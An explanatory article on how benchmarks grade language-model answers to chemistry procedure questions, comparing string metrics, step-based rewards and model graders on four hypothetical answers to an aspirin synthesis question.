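# Grading language-model answers to chemistry protocol questions against fixed answer keys, and what key matching misses

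## What is a chemistry protocol question, and what does its answer key contain?

A chemistry protocol question asks how to carry out, complete or repair a laboratory procedure. Researchers gather such questions into benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many researchers score each free-text response by how well it agrees with an answer key, an answer fixed before any model saw the question. This method is called key matching. They may compare the response with the key using a few lines of code that count shared words, or using a model grader, a second language model that reads both and assigns a score.

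A laboratory procedure involves a dozen or more decisions, and a chemist can often make several of them differently and still get the same product. An answer key is therefore less conclusive here than in arithmetic, where it is enough to grade nearly every answer.

### The parts of a procedure

Aspirin is a common preparation in teaching laboratories. Salicylic acid, a white solid, reacts with acetic anhydride, a corrosive liquid, to give aspirin and acetic acid. Suppose a benchmark asks how to prepare aspirin from 2.0 g of salicylic acid. Its key might read:

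1. Put 2.0 g of salicylic acid (14.5 mmol) in a flask and add 5.0 mL of acetic anhydride (5.4 g, 53 mmol, 3.7 equivalents).
2. Add 5 drops of 85% phosphoric acid as catalyst.
3. Warm the flask in a water bath at about 80 °C for 15 minutes.
4. Cautiously add water to destroy the excess acetic anhydride.
5. Cool the flask in ice until crystals form, filter them off and wash them with ice-cold water.
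6. Recrystallise the solid, dry it, weigh it and take its melting point.

The amounts and most of the steps follow Bellevue College's *Synthesis of Aspirin* (2014), which uses a slightly cooler bath (about 75 °C). The recrystallisation and the melting point come from Chemistry LibreTexts' *Synthesis of Aspirin (Experiment)*.

Steps 1 and 2 specify the substances, their amounts and the order of addition. The reaction conditions are the solvent, reagents, catalyst, temperature, time, concentration and atmosphere; here the excess anhydride is also the solvent, and the reaction runs in ordinary air. Steps 4 and 5 are the workup, which stops the reaction and separates the product. The chemist then purifies the product by recrystallising it, which means dissolving the solid in a little hot solvent and letting it crystallise again, so that impurities stay in the liquid. Finally, the chemist checks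 that the product is the right one. Pure aspirin melts at about 135 °C, and Chemistry LibreTexts adds a colour test with ferric chloride, which turns a red-to-violet colour if salicylic acid is left over.

Chemists compare amounts in moles rather than grams because moles count molecules, which react in fixed ratios. One molecule of salicylic acid reacts with one of acetic anhydride. With 14.5 mmol of the acid and 53 mmol of the anhydride, the acid runs out first, so it is the limiting reagent. A reagent's equivalents are its moles divided by the moles of the limiting starting material, so the anhydride comes to 53/14.5, or 3.7 equivalents. In the worked example in Reed College's *Calculations*, a chemist who has compound A and reads "1.1 molar equivalents" of B must first work out the moles of A, then multiply by 1.1.

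The limiting reagent also sets the theoretical yield, which is the most product the reaction could give. Here that is 14.5 mmol of aspirin, or about 2.6 g. Percent yield is the mass obtained as a percentage of the theoretical mass. Northern Virginia Community College's *Mole Tables* describes it as a measure of a reaction's efficiency that published accounts must include.

Some of the numbers in the key matter much more than others. Chemistry LibreTexts asks students why they need not measure the anhydride to two significant figures. There is far more of it than the reaction can use. An error of the same size in the salicylic acid would change the expected yield. The way the two figures are written does not show this difference.

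How much detail a procedure gives depends on where it was published. *Instructions for Authors* (Danheiser, 2025) sets the rules for *Organic Syntheses*, a journal whose editors have every procedure repeated in one of their own laboratories before publishing it. Authors must give each amount by volume, mass, moles and equivalents, and must say how and how fast they added each reagent. They must also state room temperature in degrees, describe colour changes and gas evolution, and show that the product is at least 97% pure. If they use a reagent in significant excess, for example above 1.5 equivalents, they must add a note explaining the excess. The anhydride in the aspirin key would need such a note.

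Most chemists write brief procedures. The University of York, in its guidance on writing synthetic procedures, traces the usual clipped style to the days when printing was expensive. "Heated to reflux for 1 h" is enough for a trained reader, who knows which glassware to assemble and how to heat it safely. A key copied from such a procedure leaves out whatever its original readers already knew. If a response explains the glassware, nothing in the key will correspond to that explanation, though a response can still be complete without it.

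### Kinds of question and the keys they need

One preparation can supply several kinds of question. The easiest to grade asks for a quantity. Bellevue's worksheet asks for the percent yield when a student starts with 2.019 g of salicylic acid and 5.2 mL of acetic anhydride and ends with 1.789 g of aspirin. The key is a single value, 67.9%. *QCBench* (2025) consists of quantitative problems from seven branches of chemistry. Baranwal and Vyas (2026) score the numerical section of *ChemPro* twice, once by exact match and once with a tolerance (a permitted distance from the key).

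Other questions leave out one condition, such as the catalyst, solvent or temperature, and the model has to supply it. The key is a word or phrase, such as "phosphoric acid". The tasks in *Chem-R* (2025) on choosing a reactant, solvent or ligand (a molecule that binds to a metal catalyst and changes how it behaves) are all multiple-choice, so grading them means comparing letters. With free-text answers, someone has to decide whether "sulfuric acid" is a mistake or another catalyst that works.

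Fault-finding questions describe a procedure that went wrong and ask why. The clearest account of how to build them comes from biology. For *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), experts took a working protocol and introduced one error serious enough to cause an unambiguous failure, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model receives the altered protocol and the bad result, and has to name a single error that would explain that result. The key is a short statement of what the expert changed. A question about aspirin synthesis might report a flask full of unreacted salicylic acid, with "the water bath was too cold" as the key.

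Real laboratory problems seldom have such a clear cause, and benchmark authors tend to grade these judgements with a rubric, a list of points or graded descriptions that each carry a stated amount of credit. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 questions on organic synthesis and materials science, most of them about how to interpret a photograph, a spectrum or a sample and what to do next. Each question has four model answers, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An answer earns three points if it gives the right judgement, explains it and includes any necessary action. It earns two if the judgement is right but something important is missing, and none if it is wrong or unsafe. In one question, the chemist has to sample a stirred mixture of solid and liquid for analysis. The experts' answer is to draw off a representative portion of both and dissolve it in methanol. A model proposed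 filtering the sample and analysing only the clear liquid, a routine operation that would have discarded the solid needed for the analysis.

The most demanding type of question requires the model to write the whole procedure. In *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model, QFANG, to turn a reaction equation into an ordered list of operations, drawn from 24 standard ones such as "Add", "Quench" and "Change temperature". The key is a complete procedure in the same format. In *ChemTriage* (2026), the model instead reviews a finished synthesis plan for feasibility and safety before anyone runs it, and the key is a reference action that a chemist has checked.

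These forms can all come from the same set of procedures. *ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,306 tasks made from 500 reactions, about fifteen per reaction. A model may have to put shuffled steps in order, judge whether a step or a condition is valid, fill a gap, choose between two versions or justify a choice from evidence. Software can check many of the answers because the procedures follow a fixed template.

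### Where keys come from

Patents are the largest source. Liu and colleagues took 905,990 reactions from Pistachio, a commercial database, and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each free-text description as a sequence of operations and then check its conversion against the original. They kept the newest tenth of the reactions for testing. They also call patents noisy and list incomplete workups among the faults.

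Published protocols are a second source, mainly in biology. Laurent and colleagues drew on the public repository protocols.io, on STAR Methods (Cell Press's methods format), and on protocols their experts supplied, some of them unpublished. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), also in biology, turns each change that working scientists made to a published protocol into a task with a weighted rubric, so the key reflects a change someone needed. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, both projects give up a clean reference key to stay closer to real scientific work.

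Other keys are written from scratch. Li and colleagues relied on 22 contributors, each with at least three years of laboratory experience, and had two other experts review every question. *ChemInsight* (2026) has 203 main questions, which are more about general organic chemistry than procedures. It includes only questions whose answers nobody can simply look up in the professional databases SciFinder and Reaxys. A company or laboratory can also produce the answers by running the reactions itself. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) takes its questions on reaction outcomes and catalyst choice from private experiments, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training text.

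The source affects what a key can contain. A patent records what one group did, but usually not what else would have worked. Li and colleagues told their question writers to record acceptable alternatives so that graders would not treat one wording or route as the only correct answer. Recording them takes an expert's time on every question, which seems impractical for 900,000 reactions.

### Why use a fixed key at all?

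The most direct way to test a procedure is to run it. *Organic Syntheses* does this, and Danheiser requires at least two successful runs of every step. Liu and colleagues held back a tenth of the patent data, about 90,000 reactions, and each new model would produce a new procedure to run for every one of them.

Having chemists read the responses is cheaper but still slow. Eight models answered all 756 questions in LabOPBench, and two model graders scored all 6,048 responses. Two human experts rescored roughly 150 responses from one model, which is about a fifth of that model's responses and one in forty of the total. Even this well-staffed project used its experts to write the keys and had them check only a sample of the grading.

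A key also stays the same, whereas chemists disagree with each other and a panel that marks this year's models may not be available for next year's. With a fixed key, every model is held to the same standard and anyone who has the key can repeat the scoring, though a model grader can introduce some variation. Li and colleagues instruct their model graders to treat the rubric as authoritative and not to replace it with general laboratory judgement. A sound answer that the question writers did not foresee may therefore get little credit.

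Multiple-choice questions could be graded just as consistently with even less effort. Laurent and colleagues say they used them in their earlier benchmark, LAB-Bench, as a concession to easier grading. They then moved to open answers because these are closer to real work, although free text is harder to judge against a key.

### Four answers to the aspirin question

Suppose four models answer the aspirin question.

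- Answer A is the key in other words and units. It starts from 0.0145 mol of "2-hydroxybenzoic acid", warms the flask to 353 K and adds "ethanoic anhydride" where the key has acetic anhydride. The Royal Society of Chemistry uses both of these names in its own version of the experiment.
- Answer B is a different procedure that also works, the one in Chemistry LibreTexts. The amounts are the same, but the catalyst is concentrated sulfuric acid, the heat comes from a steam bath, and the water goes in only after the crystals have formed. B then dissolves the crude solid in sodium bicarbonate solution, filters off insoluble by-products, brings the aspirin back out with cold hydrochloric acid and recrystallises it from ethyl acetate.
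- Answer C copies the key word for word, except that it gives the temperature as 80 °F. That is about 27 °C, a warm room, and after fifteen minutes much of the salicylic acid would probably still be there.
- Answer D copies the key but leaves out step 4. The reaction uses only 14.5 of the 53 mmol of anhydride, so nearly 4 g of a liquid that burns skin is still in the flask when the chemist starts to filter. The first water to meet it would be the washing water in the funnel.

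A chemist would pass A and B and fail C and D. B's acid is not unusual. Chemistry LibreTexts' *Synthesis of Aspirin* lists both phosphoric and sulfuric acid as suitable catalysts, and Field (2015) offers a preparation with an iron(III) catalyst instead. But C differs from the key by one letter and D by one sentence, while B shares little with it beyond the amounts and a few standard operations. A grader that went by resemblance alone would rank the four in nearly the reverse of the right order.

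If the grader fails A or B, we call it a wrongly failed answer, meaning one that would work but loses its mark because it differs from the key. If the grader passes C or D, we call it a wrongly passed answer, meaning one that would not work or would be unsafe but earns its mark because it resembles the key. The first error lowers a model's total score and the second raises it, so a benchmark that makes both equally often can report a believable average while marking many individual answers wrongly.

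Liu and colleagues give examples in which string comparison misgrades a response. It penalises a response for writing "NEt₃" where the key has "triethylamine", although both name the same substance. It deducts only a little when a response replaces sodium hydride with sodium hydroxide, a far weaker base. They call this second error a fundamental and potentially dangerous misunderstanding of the conditions the reaction needs.

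## How do string and step-by-step comparisons turn an answer into a score?

Researchers can score a response without a model grader by using code to compare its text with the key. The code is short, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time. It can check whether the texts are identical, count the words they share, count the edits needed to turn one into the other, or compare them step by step.

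### Exact match

Exact match gives one point if the response and the key are the same string and none otherwise. A difference of one capital letter or space loses the point, so researchers usually normalise both texts first by rewriting them in a standard form. In *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions*, Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict laboratory procedures from patent data. They put chemical names in lower case, deleted the spaces and replaced spelled-out Greek letters with symbols.

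That still leaves "isopropanol" and "2-propanol" as different strings. So they also looked up each name's structure in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text, and then looked up the most common name for that structure. "Dimethyl sulfoxide" becomes "CS(C)=O", which becomes "DMSO". This look-up should turn Answer A's "2-hydroxybenzoic acid" into "salicylic acid". When the answer is itself a molecule, code can compare the structures directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemCoTBench* describes a benchmark that does this with RDKit, a chemistry software package.

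Even after normalisation, exact match is far too strict for a whole procedure. Vaucher and colleagues tested their main model on 69,352 reactions, and only 3.6% of its procedures matched the patent's exactly. But when a chemist judged 500 of them alongside the patents' versions, without knowing which was which, 313 of the model's were adequate. Part of the gap arises because one wrong step stops the whole procedure from matching. The researchers estimate that the model got about 73% of individual steps exactly right. If the steps were independent, a ten-step procedure would match completely only about 4% of the time.

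### Extracting a final answer

Exact match works better if the code first extracts the answer from the response. ChemBench, a widely used set of chemistry questions from LamaLab at the University of Jena, does this. According to LamaLab's *API Reference*, the program first checks whether the model refused to answer and, if so, prompts it once more. It then searches the response with a regular expression, a pattern that describes what an answer looks like. If the search fails, a language model extracts the answer. By default this is the model being tested, and it receives the answer options but not the key.

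The program then compares what it found with the key. A multiple-choice answer must include every correct letter and no wrong one. By default, a number must be within 1% of the key. *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, a post by the head of the research group, describes trouble writing patterns to handle scientific notation and Roman numerals, which the team worked through "edge case by edge case".

LamaLab's *Welcome to ChemBench* says the software "goes beyond simple MCQ [multiple-choice question] evaluation", citing its support for decimal numbers. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, a UK government version with 2,786 questions, describes the questions as multiple-choice and "open-ended" and also scores them with regular expressions. Here, "open-ended" means the model supplies a number instead of choosing a letter. ChemBench's method could therefore grade the percent yield of an aspirin preparation,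 but not a procedure for making aspirin.

This kind of scoring is reliable, but the questions it allows may not test much reasoning. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can often answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the other options. It also notes that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 64% on ChemBench, while the older GPT-4o, which does not, scored 61%.

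### Counting shared words

For longer answers, researchers borrowed measures from machine translation and text summarisation. These are easiest to follow on a short text, so here is the aspirin key cut down to ten lines:

1. Add salicylic acid, 14.5 mmol
2. Add acetic anhydride, 53 mmol
3. Add phosphoric acid, 5 drops
4. Heat at 80 °C for 15 minutes
5. Quench with water
6. Cool in ice
7. Filter
8. Wash with cold water
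9. Recrystallise
10. Dry

That is 35 words, counting each number and unit as a word and ignoring punctuation. The four answers can be cut down in the same way:

- A changes eight words. It has "2-hydroxybenzoic" for "salicylic", "ethanoic" for "acetic", "0.0145 mol" for "14.5 mmol", "0.053 mol" for "53 mmol" and "353 K" for "80 °C".
- B keeps the first two lines and continues: add sulfuric acid, 5 drops; heat on steam bath for 15 minutes; cool in ice; quench with water; filter; add sodium bicarbonate; filter; add cold hydrochloric acid; filter; recrystallise from ethyl acetate; dry. That makes 43 words.
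- C changes "°C" to "°F".
- D leaves out line 5.

BLEU, the best-known of these measures, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n it takes the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the key, and no n-gram in the key can count more often than it occurs there. BLEU-4 combines the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words:

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

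Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of pairs, and so on. The factor b penalises short responses, which could otherwise score well by including only a few words that are likely to match. It is 1 if the response is at least as long as the key and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the key and c the length of the response. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

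C's single wrong word spoils one of its 35 words, two of its 34 pairs, three of its 33 triples and four of its 32 runs of four. The others work out as follows:

| Answer | Would a chemist pass it? | Words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 27/35 | 21/34 | 19/33 | 17/32 | 61.8 |
| B | Yes | 28/43 | 19/42 | 14/41 | 9/40 | 38.8 |
| C | No | 34/35 | 32/34 | 30/33 | 28/32 | 92.3 |
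| D | No | 32/32 | 30/31 | 28/30 | 26/29 | 86.4 |

D would have scored 94.9 without the length penalty, which multiplies its score by 0.91. Both bad answers score well above both good ones. With a pass mark of 75, all four grades would be wrong, and at most two would be right with any other pass mark.

ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, measures the share of the key's n-grams that appear in the response, whereas BLEU measures the share of the response's n-grams that appear in the key. B shares 28 words with the key, which is 65% of B's 43 words but 80% of the key's 35, so ROUGE penalizes added material less than BLEU does. D's 32 words all come from the key, but they cover only 91% of it. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. METEOR, another translation measure, also gives credit for synonyms and for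 different forms of the same word.

These measures reward style as well as content. *ChemLLM* (2024) observes that most question-and-answer benchmarks for chemical language models at the time used BLEU and ROUGE, and that an answer with factual errors could score higher because it was phrased like the key. Its solution was to write 4,100 multiple-choice questions instead. (Confusingly, that benchmark is also called ChemBench, but it has nothing to do with LamaLab's.)

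### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text)

Researchers often report the percentage of responses that reach a threshold, such as a similarity of 90%.

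Liu and colleagues describe two cases in which string comparison misgrades a response, and both can occur with chemical names. Inserting two letters, "ox", turns "sodium hydride" into "sodium hydroxide", a different base. The longer name has 16 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/16, or 88%. Changing "triethylamine" to "NEt3", an abbreviation for the same compound, takes 12 edits, and the similarity is 1 − 12/13, or 8%. In a procedure of 400 characters, the wrong base would lower the score by half a percentage point and the harmless abbreviation would lower it by three points.

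Looking names up before the comparison, as Vaucher and colleagues did, would fix the triethylamine case but help much less with the sodium hydride case. The lookup would identify the two bases as different substances, but the code would still deduct the same amount for any wrong name, whether the swap was harmless or ruined the reaction.

### Writing procedures as typed actions

Comparing laboratory steps instead of characters avoids some of these problems. Both texts must be in a fixed format that gives each step a type, such as "Add" or "Filter", and a set of properties, such as a substance or a temperature. In an early version, Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues at IBM (2020) defined 28 step types in *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures*, including a few for text that describes no usable operation. They then trained a model to convert patent prose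 into these steps. For example, "After 30 min" became "Wait 30 min", and "quenched with water" became "Quench with water".

The conversion loses some information. The researchers deliberately left out glassware because it depends on the equipment available and the scale of the reaction. Their format also had no good way to express an instruction such as "until the color disappears", so the aspirin key's instruction to cool the flask until crystals form would have lost its endpoint. The conversion does preserve order, which a bare chemical equation does not record. *OSPAR*, a collection of annotated synthesis procedures, stresses that chemists usually need to know whether to add A to B or B to A to reproduce a reaction reliably.

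A bigger difficulty for grading is that one operation can have several correct descriptions. Vaucher and colleagues note that a chemist can describe quenching a reaction or changing its pH as adding a substance. "Partition" means the same as two "Add" steps followed by "PhaseSeparation". The researchers told their annotators to stay as close as possible to the original wording, which makes the keys consistent but doesn't help a response that uses another correct description.

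In their 2021 work, the IBM group also replaced exact temperatures and times with ranges. Any temperature from 10 to 40 °C became one symbol, and any time from 3 to 10 hours became another. They reasoned that a reaction usually tolerates some variation and that patents often report these values loosely, as in "overnight". They also removed quantities, so a model could not lose credit for using ten times too much of a reagent.

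Edit distance works on actions as well as on letters. If each line of the short aspirin key is one action and a line must match completely, the bad answers, C and D, again score highest. C has one wrong line out of ten and D lacks one, so both score 90%. A has three lines that differ and scores 70%. B has 13 lines and needs eight edits, so it scores 1 − 8/13, or 38%.

Comparing only the types of action, and ignoring their properties, raises A to 100% and B to 62%. But it also raises C to 100%, because C's heating step counts as a match even though the temperature is wrong. Normalising the names and units works better here. A then matches the key on every line, while C's 80 °F becomes 27 °C and is still wrong. B stays at 38%, far below C, because its differences from the key are in the chemistry, which normalising doesn't change.

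The same model can also score very differently on different measures. In *ChemActor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to convert written procedures into actions. On one test set, its output had a BLEU-4 score of 76.9, but only 36.4% of the action sequences matched the key exactly.

### How QFANG's step reward works

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a more detailed format for their model QFANG. The format has 24 actions, plus a final statement of the yield, and each action has its own list of properties. "Change temperature", for example, can specify the mixture, the temperature, the speed of the change, the apparatus and any heating or cooling agent. Each mixture has a number, so the format can describe two solutions that are prepared separately and combined later. IBM's single sequence of steps could express this only partly.

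The researchers started with 4.4 million patent entries and removed duplicates and faulty records, leaving about 2.1 million. They then discarded any entry whose conversion would not run as Python code or did not agree with the original text, which left the 905,990 procedures in their data set.

They also used the format to grade QFANG's procedures during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. Liu and colleagues compare the first action in the response with the first in the key, the second with the second, and so on. Each action earns

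accuracy reward = format + type + necessary + optional

The four parts work like this:

- **Format** is −1 if the action does not follow the rules for any defined operation, and the scoring of that step stops there. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Type** is 1 if the action has the same type as the one in the key. If not, it is 0 and the scoring of that step stops.
- **Necessary** is the average match, from 0 to 1, of the properties that define the operation.
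- **Optional** is the average match, also from 0 to 1, of properties that matter less.

A perfect step therefore earns 3 points. A response that does not follow the required layout receives −2 points and no step-by-step scoring.

A response may also go on after the key has ended. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed penalty for these surplus steps was hard to set, since the wrong size would push the model towards procedures that were too long or too short. They let the penalty depend on the other responses in the same training batch:

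surplus penalty at step t = −(total accuracy reward at step t, over responses whose keys have a step t) ÷ (number of responses with a surplus step t)

Suppose eight responses have keys that reach step 11 and earn 2 points each there, while two others run past the end of their keys. Each surplus step then costs 16/2, or 8 points, and the rewards at step 11 average zero. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix subtracts the average reward instead of this total divided by the number of surplus steps, which would make the penalty 2 points.)

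The last part of the reward discourages the model from favouring actions that are easy to get right. Let k be an action type's share of all actions in the batch's keys, and m its share in the model's responses. Each predicted action of that type earns a bonus of (k − m) ÷ max(k, m) if this is above 0.2, and nothing otherwise. If "Wash" makes up 10% of the keys' actions but only 5% of the model's, each predicted "Wash" earns a bonus of 0.5.

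The researchers acknowledge that this scheme counts equivalent actions with different names as wrong. They accept this because it makes every step easy to check. If the key has "Quench with water" and the response has "Add water", the step earns nothing, even though the chemist would do the same thing.

When steps are compared by position, one missing or extra step also makes every later step count as wrong. If each of the ten lines of the aspirin key is worth 3 points, D earns 12 out of 30, because its first four lines match and every later line is one place too early. That is a suitably low score for an unsafe procedure. But a response that copied the whole key and added only a one-minute wait before heating would earn 9, because every later line would be one place too late, and the surplus penalty would lower that score further. C, which keeps every step in its place, would lose about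 one point. Such extra steps do occur. In one of Vaucher and colleagues' examples, the model's procedure was identical to the patent's except for an additional period of stirring.

### How well does copying do?

Liu and colleagues used the step reward only for training, and reported results using text measures and a model grader. The text measures include Seq-O, which compares only the order of the action verbs. For comparison, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 the procedures for the most similar reactions in the training data as examples. They also tried a method without a language model, which finds the most similar known reaction and copies its procedure unchanged.

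| Method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Responses at least 90% similar to the key | Seq-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest procedure | 39.1 | 50.0 | 1.0% | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 31.8 | 57.4 | 0.0% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 with three examples | 54.4 | 66.9 | 0.6% | 61.1 |
| QFANG (8 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning) | 61.3 | 69.7 | 0.3% | 70.9 |

QFANG leads on most of the measures, probably in part because it was trained on the same kind of patent text and, in the final stage, rewarded directly for agreeing with the key. That stage, reinforcement learning, raised its BLEU-4 from 59.4 to 61.3.

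Copied procedures can score well even though each was written for a different reaction, and a chemist who followed one exactly would normally make the wrong compound. Copying beats GPT-5 on Seq-O and produces more near-identical texts than any other method in the comparison, including QFANG. Liu and colleagues suggest that many test reactions have close relatives in the training data. Copying is also far ahead of GPT-4o on Seq-O but behind it on METEOR, so a benchmark that published only one of these measures could rank either method first. *ChemInsight* criticises chemistry benchmarks in general for reporting a single number, which hides where a model goes wrong.

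The IBM results from 2021 show how much of a score comes from the way procedures are written. A procedure picked at random from the training data, for an unrelated reaction, had a BLEU score of 35.1. The nearest known procedure, adapted to the new reaction, scored 53.2, and the best trained model scored 54.7. A random procedure therefore got nearly two-thirds of the best score regardless of the question, because almost every organic preparation involves adding, stirring, filtering and concentrating something.

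To check whether QFANG was only recalling similar examples, Liu and colleagues grouped the test reactions by how similar they were to the training data. Every model scored lower when the nearest training procedure was less similar, but GPT-5's scores fell more steeply than QFANG's. This is fair evidence that QFANG does more than copy, but it doesn't show that the procedures would work, because the scores measure agreement with the patent. The researchers consider such text measures insufficient for judging a chemical procedure, so they used a model grader for that.

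## How does a language model grade an answer against a key?

A program sends the grader one block of text containing the question, the key, the response and instructions. The grader writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict in a fixed format, such as a number or the line "VERDICT: CORRECT". The program finds the verdict, stores it and averages it with the others to get the tested model's score.

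The grader can match "2-hydroxybenzoic acid" to salicylic acid without a look-up because it compares meaning. When the response differs in meaning from the key, the grade depends mostly on the grader's instructions. Researchers use three main designs: a single right-or-wrong verdict, a grade chosen from described levels, and separate verdicts on a list of points.

### One right-or-wrong verdict

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (2026) includes 100 public olympiad-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each answer is a number, an expression, a formula, a name or a short phrase. GPT-5 grades the answers, with instructions to "grade it strictly, but fairly". It must accept an answer that fully matches the reference or is equivalent to it. Equivalents include a rearranged expression, another name for the same compound, the same quantity in other units, and a number that agrees after rounding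 to one decimal place, as 6.69 does with 6.7. It must mark any other answer incorrect. A model's score is the share of its answers marked correct, averaged over 20 runs.

OpenAI wrote these instructions for short answers, but a grader could apply them to the aspirin question. Answer A should pass because it gives the key in other names and units. C should fail because 80 °F is not 80 °C, and D should fail because the grader must check that the answer is complete. The grader would then grade three of the four answers correctly, compared with at most two for BLEU-4.

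The fourth answer, B, uses sulfuric acid, which is not another name for phosphoric acid, so a grader that follows the instructions closely will fail it, but one that takes "equivalent" to mean "gives the same product" will pass it. A grader may also overlook C's one wrong letter in a page of matching text.

The wording of the instructions can greatly affect how well a model grades. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 17 open-weight models as graders on two computer-science exams. A short preamble describing the grader as strict made 14 of them too inaccurate to use, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Further training on about 3,900 graded examples nearly removed the effect in five small models.

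### One grade against described levels

The two graders that Li and colleagues use for LabOPBench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, see the question, the response and the four model answers, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. They do not see the photographs or spectra, and they do not know which model wrote the response. Each grader works through the same steps:

1. **Decide what to grade.** The whole response gets one grade unless the question itself has separate parts. In that case the grader scores each part and takes the average.
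2. **Find the first real answer.** The grader scores only the first substantive claim or the first complete procedure. Later alternatives count only if they contradict it, change the final recommendation or introduce a danger. A response therefore gains nothing by listing five causes in the hope that one is right.
3. **Choose the closest model answer.** The match must be in meaning, and the response must contain everything that sets that level apart, such as both the cause and the remedy.
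4. **Apply the caps.** A response that diagnoses a different problem gets at most 1 point. One that is plausible in general but misses the key point of this situation gets at most 0.5. An unsafe response gets 0.
5. **Use half points sparingly.** A score of 2.5, for example, requires everything in the two-point answer and part of what distinguishes the three-point answer.
6. **Return a score and a reason.** The reason must identify the claim that the grader scored, the level it matched and why it did not reach the next one.

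A model's final score is its points as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the two graders. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 45.8%.

The 0.5 cap is meant to keep fluent general advice from earning much credit. Two experts classified errors made by the three best models on 100 of the questions. In about 7% of these errors, the model applied a common laboratory rule where the evidence called for something else.

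Someone would have to describe the four levels to grade the aspirin answers this way. Suppose the full key is worth 3, the same procedure without recrystallisation is worth 2, and a procedure that leaves the excess anhydride in the flask is worth 0. A then gets 3, and D gets 0 because the question writer foresaw the omission. Without the description of level 0, the grader would have to identify the danger itself, and it might give D a 2 as a correct procedure with something missing.

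C resembles the three-point answer almost everywhere. It loses its points only if the grader detects the difference in unit and infers that the reaction would barely start. Under Li and colleagues' instructions, a different operation with a similar effect cannot earn full credit unless the rubric allows it. If the question writer listed sulfuric acid and a steam bath as alternatives, B gets 3. Otherwise the grader might mark B as missing the key point and give it 0.5.

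### Separate verdicts on a list of points

The research questions in *FrontierScience* are longer. Each would take a scientist at least three to five hours and comes with an expert-written rubric worth ten points. In a sample question about an electrically conducting polymer, one point requires the response both to recognise that the starting material needs a highly active catalyst and to state that molybdenum catalysts are more reactive here than ruthenium ones.

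The grader explains its decision on each item, adds up the points and returns the total. A total of seven or more counts as a success. The instructions require the grader to follow the rubric even if it assesses the answer as right and the rubric as wrong. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that this kind of grading is less objective than comparing one number or expression with another.

Here is how a rubric built from the aspirin key might work. The points and their weights are invented for illustration.

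| Rubric point | Credit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combines salicylic acid with excess acetic anhydride | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds phosphoric acid as catalyst | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heats at about 80 °C for 15 minutes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Destroys the excess anhydride with water before filtering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cools in ice and filters off the crystals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
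| Recrystallises the solid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dries the product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **7** | **8** | **8** |

All four answers reach seven points and count as successes, and the two bad ones score higher than B. The grader applied the key correctly in every row, but credit for the good steps makes up for the one step that ruins the preparation or makes it dangerous. Making the water step compulsory, or worth at least four points, would make D fail. If the key accepted "a suitable acid catalyst" and enough heat, instead of only its own choices, B would get full marks. Either change requires a chemist to decide which parts of the procedure are essential.

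Adding up points describes how people mark some chemistry answers. *Autorubric* (2026) uses 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, with human marks and 27 yes-or-no criteria. On three of the questions, giving each criterion a fixed weight reproduces the markers' scores almost exactly. But these questions ask students to explain subjects such as ionisation energies. A student who misses one point in an explanation can still be right about the others, whereas one bad step in a procedure can spoil everything after it.

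*ChemLabs on ChemO* (2025), a study of chemistry olympiad problems, starts from full marks and deducts for each error. That could suit procedures better, since an answer with a fatal error could lose all the marks. But where the official rubric is all-or-nothing, a model grader gives partial credit based on how closely the response matches the reference solution in meaning, so an answer like C could score well.

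### Giving some of the checks to software

A model grader may misread a structure or a unit that a few lines of code would check correctly every time. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) splits competition-level chemistry problems into subquestions, each with its own scoring points, and therefore uses software to check structures, equations and computed values. The software converts them to a standard form and tests whether they are chemically equivalent, so two different SMILES strings for one molecule count as the same answer.

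The model grader scores only flexible answers, such as explanations of mechanisms and experimental reasoning. For each point, it returns a verdict, the evidence for it and a confidence level. People review the low-confidence verdicts and borderline cases. The researchers archive every request and verdict so they can trace a published score back to individual points.

On the aspirin question, these checks would settle whether A's names and C's temperature match the key, but a person or another model would first have to extract the temperature from the prose. Normalising does the same in a string comparison. Grading D's missing step would still depend on the rubric and the model grader. B might score lower than before, because software would always reject sulfuric acid as a different substance.

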